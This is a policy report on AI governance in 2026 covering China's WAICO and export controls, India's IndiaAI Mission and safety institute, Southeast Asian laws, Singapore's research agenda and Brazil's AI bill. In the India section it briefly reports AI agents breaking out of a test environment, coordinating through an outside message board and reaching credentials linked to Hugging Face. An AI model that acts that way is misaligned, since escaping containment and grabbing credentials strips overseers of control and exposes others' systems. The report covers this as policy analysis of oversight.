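The 2026 conference in Shanghai was a much bigger diplomatic occasion. The Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) counts representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, and quotes a vice-mayor who called it China's first high-level diplomatic event on AI. China issued two more action plans there, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics, and an initiative on how AI agents from different makers should work together. It also offered developing countries 5,000 places on specialised AI courses, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University.

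The Xiong'an Vision has the weakest authority of the four because no government signed it. Xinhua's *China hosts global governance forum to pool wisdom for better future* (2026) reports that the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs hosted nearly 400 guests from politics, universities, business and the media at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. The Vision is the forum's closing document and represents the views of these participants, who came from 97 countries and international organisations.

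Only one of the ten points in the vision document from the 2026 Global Governance Forum in Xiong'an concerns AI. The full text, in Xinhua's *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）发布《论坛愿景文件》* (2026), says that the UN should be the central platform for governing AI, that countries should build an open-source ecosystem responsibly, and that AI should stay under human control at all times. It compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The paragraph on AI does not mention frontier models, Africa, Latin America or Asia, although *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) presents the document as China's call to give those three regions equitable access to frontier AI.

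China's wording on safety barely changed from 2023 to 2026. The first and last documents in the series both mention human control, but neither specifies what a developer must be able to stop or who would check. Over the same period, China's offers to developing countries became more concrete, with numbers of training places and an organisation that governments can join.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

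In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The organisation is based in Shanghai. Caixin Global (2026) reported that it is an independent intergovernmental body outside the UN system.

The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia from BRICS, along with Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos, Venezuela and Cameroon. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia and Cuba. Eight more countries signed two weeks later. CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, and the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV adds Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By 9 November China counted 38 founding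 members, about a fifth of UN membership.

At least six of the eleven countries on the official BRICS list have therefore joined, counting China and Iran. That is a higher share than in the UN as a whole, but the governments signed individually rather than as a bloc.

Governments' choice of representatives hints at what they want from the organization. Indonesia's signatory was Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI and digital development. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, the minister for management and innovation in public services, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). These officials are responsible for growth and better services, and presumably came mainly for those.

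WAICO is not yet operating. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first country to ratify it. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would press ahead with making WAICO operational, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, Xinhua reported. Guo did not mention any power to test models, inspect developers or punish breaches.

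The official purpose of the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) is to promote cooperation and steer AI in a healthy direction. It could still help with safety, for example by training officials to evaluate models or by passing on warnings about incidents. To prevent a loss of control over AI, though, it would need authority over companies that are mostly American. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes WAICO as central to a Chinese approach that competes with an American one built on export controls.

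China's own proposals are also in tension. The Xiong'an participants wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, but WAICO has its own members and headquarters and sits outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing, which suggests that he did not regard WAICO as a hostile rival. But a small country with few AI specialists may send them to Shanghai and have nobody left to send to a UN meeting in Geneva.

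### Open models and the export controls

China's most attractive offer to poorer countries is free, open-weight models. A university in Nairobi that has the necessary chips can download one, adapt it to Swahili and keep using it without anyone's permission, and no official in Beijing or Washington can switch it off.

Chinese state media promote the country's open models as a form of diplomacy. In July 2026 Xinhua put their total downloads at more than 10 billion and said that over 170,000 models had been derived from just one of them. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one programmer or automated system can fetch the same file many times, but the scale is still far beyond that of any training course. Just before the Shanghai conference, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Xinhua called the largest open model in the world. *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (Hu,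 2026) reports that Pan Jingyu, who directs a Chinese centre for AI cooperation with members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, said that cheap, open Chinese models give the Global South a chance to leapfrog.

When Xi encouraged open source in Shanghai, the commerce ministry had already been leading closed-door talks since June 2026 on how to limit foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu were among the companies involved. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

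On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of export-controlled technologies. It adds 40 items, 23 of them on AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Of the 40, 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The bans would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents used in defence, key infrastructure or central government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

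The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. A separate rule requiring exporters to register in advance took effect on the day of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026).

The draft exempts AI technologies that "have already entered the public domain" through open-source releases and academic papers, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). This would protect the model that the university in Nairobi downloaded last year, but would give less protection to next year's model, whose technology will not be public until the developer publishes it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. A ministry can still delay or refuse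 a simplified licence.

The controls would also not cover access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a foreign customer send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. This access is often cheap, and the customer needs no chips of its own. But it creates the kind of dependence that Kenya's minister complained about at the Security Council, because the supplier can raise the price or cut the connection. If Beijing used its licences to hold back the weights of its best models while allowing API access, developing countries could still use those models but would lose the independence that made open models so appealing.

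The safety case for the draft is uneven. The commerce ministry warned specifically that criminals or hostile states could use AI to write malicious code and attack infrastructure. It also spoke of preventing "the risk of losing control over technologies", which almost certainly refers to China losing control of who has the technology, rather than to AI escaping its makers' control. The ministry was explaining controls on biomedicine and solar manufacturing as well as AI, and it named "improper proliferation" alongside this risk.

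A restriction on powerful open models could reduce catastrophic risk whatever its motive. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. The TC260 framework raises this problem. According to the Trivium China Podcast, officials are weighing security risks against the competitiveness of Chinese models, so the final rules may reflect commercial needs as much as safety.

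### Concern about risk or a bid for influence

China's leaders may be sincerely worried about advanced AI. The best evidence is what Chinese institutions write for domestic audiences. TC260 addressed its warnings about self-replicating AI to domestic developers, and the CAC published a commentary about humanity's survival for Chinese readers. Both were unlikely to win China votes from African governments. Xi's remark about loss of control also matters, because Chinese officials and companies treat the leader's words as a guide to what they should work on.

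*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many such statements and concludes that China wants to coordinate with others on the problem. MIRI is an American group that campaigns for an international halt to developing superintelligence, so it has an interest in showing that Beijing would be a willing partner. The quotations are genuine, but the paper leaves out contrary evidence, such as the think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low rank.

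China has also asked the United States, its main rival, for talks on AI. In October 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control and should discuss global rules for it (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). This suggests that China wants more than to lead the developing world against Washington, although offering talks does not commit China to anything until the United States accepts.

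The other reading is that China uses AI governance to gain influence. Some Chinese scholars state this aim openly. Jiang lists stronger global influence as one of three motives for cooperation within BRICS, and writes that the group must act together to "offset developed countries’ advantages in discourse and rule-making". WAICO fits this reading because it gives China a headquarters, grateful partners and a central part in setting the agenda, and because China launched it while the United States was tightening its controls on chips.

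China's choices about binding commitments also support this reading. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led 22 countries in a declaration that called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and raised the idea of an international inspectorate. Mills reports that China declined to sign, as did the United States and Britain. If the report is right, China stayed out of a text that would have turned its own language about human control into a duty for its companies. But China may have objected to the sponsors or the inspectorate rather than the testing, and the American and British refusals show that a country can have reasons to decline other than seeking influence in the Global South.

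A government may both fear losing control of AI and want to write the rules for it. These motives lead to different behaviour when safety conflicts with other goals, and China's domestic record is the best guide to what it would do then. China has made its companies accept delays and official tests to control what chatbots say, but it has not yet imposed anything comparable to prevent a loss of control. Its leaders seem to take the danger seriously enough to study it and mention it in speeches, but not enough to slow down Chinese developers while they compete with American ones.

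Chinese authorities could change their approach faster than most governments because the CAC already registers models, and public laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing know how to test for deception and self-replication. To turn the framework's warnings into law, the CAC would have to add such tests to its assessment and extend the assessment to models that companies use only internally.

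## India and Southeast Asia

In March 2024, India briefly tried something similar to China's requirement that companies register a chatbot before offering it to the public. On 1 March, its IT ministry told large platforms to get the government's permission before releasing AI models that were unreliable or still under test, but it dropped the requirement on 15 March after start-ups and investors protested. Since then, India has put most of its money into access to AI and relied on existing laws and voluntary promises for safety. Most Southeast Asian governments have done much the same, although Vietnam has passed a general AI law and Singapore funds research on keeping advanced systems under control.

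### India's spending on chips and on safety

India's main AI programme is the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, and set aside 44% of that for computing power. Safe and Trusted AI, the part that pays for safety research, got about $2.5 million, or 0.2% of the total budget.

The compute money subsidises the rental of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Users pay ₹65 an hour, about 70 US cents, according to ISPP's *India’s AI Push* (2026). The supply grew quickly at first. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) reports more than 18,000 GPUs in January 2025. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the government's main policy document on AI risk, reports 38,231 by the end of that August.

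In February 2026 the Indian government said it was adding 20,000 more GPUs, which would bring the total to about 58,000. Its long-term target is 100,000, according to PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary of the policy. But in late March ISPP still put the number available at just over 38,000, so the supply had barely changed in seven months.

These chips are unlikely to produce a frontier model. Fourteen companies supply them from data centres in six cities, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*, and many start-ups and researchers share them. By contrast, the American developer xAI had about 200,000 chips at one site in Memphis in 2025. The Mission has instead helped Indian companies such as Sarvam AI build models for Indian languages, some of which beat leading frontier models on regional tests.

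In September 2026, after researchers at American companies had warned of catastrophe, reporters asked India's IT ministry whether the country would slow its AI push. Ministry sources replied that India had no reason to pause because "we are not at the frontier end of it," according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). The reply addresses whether Indian research is dangerous, but not what India should do about dangerous research elsewhere.

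### A safety institute spread across universities

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. It has a hub-and-spoke structure, in which universities, research bodies and companies take on projects that the IndiaAI Mission funds. This is cheap to start because the government does not have to hire a large team, but it leaves few people whose main job is to test the newest models.

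The institute's duties are broad on paper. Ravindran and colleagues wanted it to test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators and represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes. They also recommended that it get "adequate resources" and a dedicated secretariat, which suggests that it still lacked both in November 2025. They described technical work on removing bias, protecting privacy, explaining a model's decisions and removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. A year after the launch, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described tools and frameworks as still under development. Neither account mentions testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

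In October 2026, twenty months after the minister's announcement, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that without such an institute, other countries would define what safety means for the developing world. The same month, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained that India had no benchmarks of its own, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

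India also has trouble getting access to advanced models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing to give selected companies an advanced model for finding weaknesses in important software. By July, India was negotiating with the United States for access to the model to test its own critical systems. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said that models already available to India could do 60–70% of the work, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). For the rest, India needed the agreement of Anthropic and, in practice, the US government.

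### What the Guidelines say about loss of control

The November 2025 Guidelines treat loss of control more seriously than India's speeches at the United Nations would suggest. They list it as one of six categories of AI risk, alongside malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security, and warn that advanced systems "may create covert protocols" or work together in ways that people cannot stop. Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, wrote the preface. When discussing the Guidelines, he mentioned predictions that AGI is "just two years away", according to telecomlive's *Govt committee lays down guidelines for AI governance in India*.

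The committee's remedies are for organisations that use AI. A person should be able to review or override a system at critical decision points. Where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading, the committee suggested automatic limits such as circuit breakers. Companies in critical sectors should also test and monitor their systems and keep records that an auditor can follow.

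If an agent running part of Gujarat's power grid behaved strangely, an engineer with an override might prevent a blackout. Such measures would do little about a model that escaped from its developer abroad. The committee did not propose testing frontier models before release or limiting training.

### Why India preferred existing law

The Guidelines are not binding. They conclude that India does not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks" and favour regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. For example, the central bank would oversee a bank's lending software, and someone who made a fake video to impersonate another person could face charges under the criminal code and the Information Technology Act.

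Their first argument was about growth. One of the seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and the committee advised regulators to avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless necessary. It also noted that Indian regulators, who would have to enforce any new law, had limited capacity. Voluntary measures could produce evidence about which rules worked, and the government could later make those that did compulsory. In December 2025 a junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, defended this approach to parliament as risk-based and "evidence-led", according to ANI's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025).

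This approach works for harms that happen often. For example, a national database of AI incidents, which the committee also proposed, could show that hiring software keeps rejecting women, and a regulator could then act. The approach is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, because a government that waits for evidence of the first one will be too late to prevent it. Near misses are the best substitute for such evidence, and several occurred in 2026.

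### The promised AI law

In one of those incidents, AI agents broke out of a test environment, coordinated through an outside message board and reached credentials linked to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes the debate that followed in India. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured wanted a regulator with the power to investigate incidents and delay an unsafe release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, thought a broad law would burden start-ups in a country that mostly uses other people's models. Mangalwedhe wanted binding rules for companies that use AI in areas such as credit and hiring, and would reconsider the rules for developers once an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale.

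Balaraman Ravindran, who had chaired the Guidelines committee, also wanted more safeguards. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) blamed unchecked training runs for the agents' behaviour and called for independent checks and rules on who gets access to which systems. The ministry said that companies already had to report such incidents as cybersecurity incidents, and that it was tightening the deadlines and content requirements for these reports.

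Vaishnaw then changed the government's position. On 8 October 2026, the minister promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month, with safety as "the most important point", but gave deepfakes as the example, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later, Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold and called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw also urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology, but did not explain the change in position or describe any duties for companies.

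The consultation paper did not appear that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. This may equally be an excuse for a missed deadline, but if it is the real reason, frontier AI is already influencing an Indian law that has not yet been drafted.

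### MANAV and the "glass box"

Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented five general principles for AI at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026. He called them MANAV, the Hindi word for human. The letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate systems. India TV's *PM Modi presents India's MANAV AI vision* (2026) quotes the first three in Modi's words, and DQIndia's *Prime Minister Narendra Modi’s AI Impact Summit inaugural address* summarizes all five. None of the principles refers specifically to frontier models or loss of control.

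Modi's demand for a "glass box", as opposed to a "black box" whose workings nobody can see, is closer to frontier safety. He wanted the safety rules of AI to be transparent. In *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (PMINDIA, 2026), he presented this as one of three suggestions for ethical AI, along with a trusted global data framework and the embedding of human values. A law based on this idea could make OpenAI or Google publish the limits they set for their models and let outsiders check whether the models follow them.

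No such law has followed. The Press Information Bureau wrote that safeguards under MANAV "translate ethical intent into enforceable standards", but the safeguards it listed were auditing tools, privacy-preserving design and risk frameworks, which a company can ignore. India's binding rules on AI content require platforms to label synthetic images, video and audio and to attach permanent information about their origin. A platform that doesn't can lose its protection from liability for what users post, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*. These rules are strict, but they deal with deception by people, and the government issued them before Modi spoke.

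### A Global South leader with American chips

India often speaks for developing countries on AI. It chaired BRICS in 2026 and was the first Global South country to host a summit in the AI series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes how the focus moved from existential risk at Bletchley Park to the practical effects of AI at the New Delhi summit.

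On 20 February, on the sidelines of the same summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of critical minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Krishnan signed for India. Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) quotes the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, calling it the coalition that would define the century's "economic and technological order". The two countries also signed a statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*.

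American companies are building much of India's AI infrastructure. Google promised $15 billion in October 2025 for a data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, and two months later Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for cloud and AI in India. The government has offered data centres a long tax holiday to attract more investment.

India and the UAE belong to both BRICS and Pax Silica. *India Joins Pax Silica*, published by India's World, lists the UAE, Qatar and Singapore among the founding signatories. Neither India nor the UAE is known to have signed up to WAICO, China's new AI organisation. Both can therefore use a BRICS summit to ask for a fairer distribution of AI while relying on the United States for the hardware.

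These ties could give India some influence over frontier safety. *India's AI Gambit*, a report from the Indian think tank NatStrat, argues that India can demand responsible behaviour from leading AI companies because it supplies them with customers, talent and data. The government has not used this leverage much. In the Glasswing talks it sought access to an advanced model, but there is no sign that it asked for conditions on how Anthropic develops the next one.

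India's strongest step on frontier risk is its safety institute. A funded institution is among the best evidence of a state's position, but this one has little money and has not yet shown that it can test frontier models. India's clearest official statement of concern, the passage on loss of control in the Guidelines, is not legally binding.

### Indonesia

Indonesia is the only Southeast Asian member of BRICS. Its national AI strategy, published in 2020, runs to 2045 and prioritizes health, government services, education, food security and smart cities. In 2023 the communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics that set no penalties.

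The ministry published a draft national roadmap and draft ethics guidelines for comment in August 2025, and planned to turn both into presidential regulations. The roadmap is mainly a plan for growth. It covers training, research and computing power, and raises the idea of a state-backed fund for Indonesian AI. A regulation based on it would commit ministries to developing the industry, but would not require developers to prove that their models are safe.

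Indonesia has nevertheless shown that it can act against a frontier company. In January 2026 it temporarily blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users made sexual images of real people with it without their consent. Malaysia did the same a day later. Both countries could use their power to block products to require safety tests as well.

Indonesia has addressed loss of control only at the most basic level. In a speech about military AI, its foreign minister told the Security Council that humans must stay in command.

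### Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam

Three of the ten BRICS partner countries are in Southeast Asia, and they are at different stages of legislating on AI. Malaysia issued voluntary AI ethics guidelines in September 2024 and opened a National AI Office that December. Its digital ministry then began work on an AI bill. Thailand has been drafting AI legislation since 2022, and in 2025 its Electronic Transactions Development Agency consulted the public on new principles.

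Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025, the first in Southeast Asia, and it took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk and puts the heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. One of its principles is that people must keep control of AI and be able to intervene.

Vietnam has a binding AI law, the strongest form of commitment, and in that sense has gone further than India or Indonesia. But the law classifies systems mainly by how people use them and whom they could harm, so it works best for products such as medical software in a Hanoi hospital. Its principle of human control protects against an accident involving a frontier system only if that system operates in Vietnam.

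Thailand's drafts have not been adopted and deal with ordinary uses of AI, so they are weak evidence of any position on frontier risk. Malaysia's main contribution has been regional. As chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2025, it promoted an ASEAN AI Safety Network, and at their October summit in Kuala Lumpur the leaders agreed to set it up. For now, Malaysia's commitment amounts to a signed declaration. It would be stronger if the network got its own money and staff.

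### ASEAN's voluntary guides

The network builds on two documents that ASEAN had already published. The *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* of February 2024 gives companies and governments seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability. It also explains how to assess a system's risks and decide how closely a person should supervise it. Compliance is voluntary, which made it easier for countries as different as Singapore and Laos to agree.

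ASEAN published a second guide, on generative AI, in early 2025. It names six risks: mistakes by systems that people treat as human, false information, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private data, and bias. The list does not include loss of control or help with weapons, even though Singapore was by then funding research on such dangers.

### Singapore as a test case

Singapore belongs to the Group of 77, although it is one of the world's richest countries. If membership in that group defines the Global South, then the Global South includes at least one country that does not neglect frontier safety.

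Singapore designated a centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million (about US$36 million) for research on digital trust, roughly fifteen times what India set aside for its whole Safe and Trusted AI programme, though some of Singapore's money went to subjects such as privacy. Singapore has also built practical testing tools such as AI Verify, which *India AI Governance Guidelines* describes, and takes part in joint tests with other countries' institutes. In voluntary guidance published in January 2026, it advises companies to limit what AI agents can access and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval.

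Singapore's best-known contribution is the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. In April 2025 the government brought together more than 100 participants from eleven countries, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions and from leading AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Xue Lan and others turned the discussions into a research agenda, which they published in May.

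The agenda has three parts. The first is assessment, which means measuring what a system can do and how much harm it could cause, including whether it could escape human control. The second is development, which means working out how to specify what a system should do, build it to that specification and check the result. The third is control after deployment, which means finding ways to monitor a system, intervene when it misbehaves and shut it down even if it resists. The parts are successive safeguards, so a fault that survives development may still show up in monitoring.

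The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities concentrates on research that rivals have a reason to share. Competing aircraft makers all gain from knowing why a plane crashed, because another crash would frighten passengers away from all of them. Similarly, an American and a Chinese laboratory could share a method for detecting deception in a model without revealing how to build a stronger one. This focus made it possible for people from rival countries to agree, but it left out the harder questions of who should pay for the research, which results should stop a release, and who could order a company to stop. The signatories were experts, and the document commits no government, including Singapore's.

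Singapore is unusual in having strong universities, ample public money and close ties to American technology companies. Its example doesn't show what Laos or Nepal would do, but it does show that a country without a frontier developer can work on the risk of losing control of AI if it has the resources and the will. A lack of resources may explain why poorer neighbours do less, but it explains India's choice less well, because India had $1.25 billion for AI and gave 0.2% of it to safety. Of the countries in this section, Singapore has gone furthest on frontier risk, with a funded institution and technical research on control, but its laws don't require frontier developers to use the results.

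## Brazil, South Africa and their regions

A bill before Brazil's Congress would require developers of powerful general-purpose models to record, before they sell a model, how they tested it and which risks remain. Neither India nor Singapore has such a requirement, and South Africa has nothing comparable. South Africa's government published a draft AI policy in April 2026, but the minister responsible withdrew it sixteen days later because some of the academic references did not exist.

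Brazil's AI bill is long and specific and would bind companies, so it is the best test of the common view that Latin American and African governments regulate AI to protect people's rights and ignore catastrophic risk.

### What Brazil's bill would ban and require

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill, PL 2338/2023, while he was president of the Senate. In December 2024 the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, gave the Senate's AI committee a nearly final text, the *Complementação de Voto*. The version the full Senate passed days later may differ in some details.

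The bill sorts AI systems by the harm they could do, much as European Union law does. It bans a short list outright:

- systems meant to manipulate people into harming themselves or others
- systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime
- systems that help to make sexual images of children
- "social scoring" of citizens by the state
- live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for police work
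- autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action

The bill that the Senate passed kept the ban on autonomous weapons, according to Vilela in the newspaper BSB Capital. But the bill exempts AI developed and used only for national defence, so the ban would not cover the armed forces, the most likely users. The exemption was still in the text before the lower house in September 2025, when the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil quoted it in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025).

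High-risk systems are legal but carry duties. They include AI that decides who gets a job, a university place or a welfare payment, and AI that helps run power grids, diagnose patients or control borders. A company in Recife that used software to filter job applicants, for example, would have to document how the software works, test its reliability and check for discriminatory results. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision. Before going on the market, the software would also need an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, with the conclusions published except for any trade secrets.

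Senators weakened the bill in places to get it through. Gomes removed the systems that internet platforms use from the high-risk list, arguing that the wording was too vague and that the law must not affect free expression. Brasil de Fato reported that the removal was part of a deal between the government and the opposition, who had fought over passages on disinformation. An initial risk assessment, which earlier drafts required of everyone, became merely good practice for most systems.

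### Duties on general-purpose models

The initial assessment stayed compulsory for developers of general-purpose and generative models. They would have to assess a model's expected level of risk, including whether it carries "systemic risk". If it does, they would have to describe the model, document the tests they ran to find and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, and record the risks they could not remove before offering it commercially. They would also have to publish a summary of the training data and write instructions that other companies can follow. The same duties would apply if the developer released the model under an open-source licence.

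Several senators proposed limiting these duties to high-risk uses, which would have excused developers whose models had no fixed use. Gomes rejected the amendments, so the Senate kept the rules aimed at the models themselves. Because senators had explicitly tried to remove these rules, keeping them is stronger evidence of intent than if nobody had noticed them.

The bill moves away from frontier safety in its definition of systemic risk, which covers possible harm from a general-purpose model "with significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". European law instead bases systemic risk on a model's abilities, and presumes it once training has used more than a set amount of computing power. The Brazilian text has no such threshold, so a developer would first have to work out which rights its model might affect.

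This wording can still be read broadly. An engineered virus that killed a million people would violate the fundamental right to life, and a regulator could decide that the risk was foreseeable, but the bill leaves that decision to the regulator.

| Subject | In the committee text | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People must be able to understand high-risk systems and intervene in them; regulators may class a system as high-risk if it is hard to control | Any reference to AI that evades or resists its operators |
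| Biological and chemical weapons | Nothing by name | Tests of whether a model would help to make them |
| Cyberattacks | Cybersecurity is a founding principle, and a threat to it can make a system high-risk | Tests of a model's own hacking ability |
| Model evaluation | The developer documents its tests and the remaining risks; the regulator can order audits of high-risk systems | Independent tests before release, and results that would block it |
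| Serious incidents | Companies report them, including threats to life and failures of critical infrastructure | A deadline, which regulators would set later |

Even the rule on human oversight lets a company go without oversight when it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided the company finds an effective alternative. That is sensible for software that blocks fraudulent payments in milliseconds, but it would be a poor rule for a frontier agent, because people most need to be able to stop the systems they find hardest to supervise.

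The common view is about half right for Brazil. Rights shape the whole bill, and it was not written with runaway AI in mind. But a regulator could use its testing and reporting duties to address that risk without going back to Congress. The simplest way would be through codes of practice, which the bill lets developers write and the regulator approve. The European Union's code for general-purpose models already covers loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Brazil could accept a similar one.

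### Would the law reach a developer in California?

Brazil's AI bill would probably apply to an American company that sells a model in Brazil. Under the bill, placing a system on the market means first making it available to users, whether or not they pay. A foreign developer with subscribers in São Paulo would therefore have to give the regulator the same documents as a Brazilian one. However, the opening article refers only to AI systems "in Brazil" and does not specify when a company without an office there is covered.

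The bill's duties also begin late, because it exempts research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real conditions. If an agent escaped while its developer was training it in California or using it internally, the developer would not have broken any Brazilian rule. China's registration system has the same gap.

The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) would coordinate enforcement, while existing regulators would cover their own sectors, such as the central bank for banking. The bill caps fines at R$50 million (about $9 million) per infringement and, for companies, at 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil. Fines of that size would matter little to a company that spends billions on a training run. A suspension would hurt it more, because the ANPD could stop a system from operating in Brazil, and could do so before a case was over if it feared irreparable harm. The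 penalties also include suspending a system's development, but Brazilian officials could not enforce that abroad.

Brazil has shown that it will use powers of this kind. In July 2024 the ANPD ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and lifted the order only after Meta agreed to inform users and let them opt out. A month later the Supreme Court blocked the social network X nationwide. X came back in October, after paying its fines and naming a legal representative. Brazil has more than 200 million people, and a frontier company that wants them as customers would have reason to take the ANPD seriously.

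Open-weight models are harder to regulate. A Chinese laboratory can post a model on a foreign website without having any revenue or staff in Brazil. A Brazilian start-up that downloads the model and changes it substantially then counts as a developer. The duties could fall on the start-up, which knows little about how the model was trained, while the laboratory ignores them.

At most, therefore, Brazil could demand evidence of safety as a condition of entering its market. Companies that already produce the documents for Europe could comply with little extra effort, so the demand would add little pressure.

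### Two years in the lower house

The bill has not become law. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 without recording individual votes, though three senators spoke against it, according to Congresso em Foco. It went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). A special committee of the Chamber held twelve public hearings between May and September, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) summarised.

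In December 2025 Brazil's government proposed a companion bill to set up the national system of AI regulators (text reproduced in Marques Junior, 2025). The bill repeats part of what the Senate had already passed, probably because Brazil's constitution allows only the president to propose laws that create or reorganise federal agencies. A court could therefore have struck down a system that senators designed themselves.

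The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote in June 2026. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report and that Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first. Such an agreement matters because any change the deputies make sends the bill back to the Senate. By July, the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026). On 1 October, the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026).

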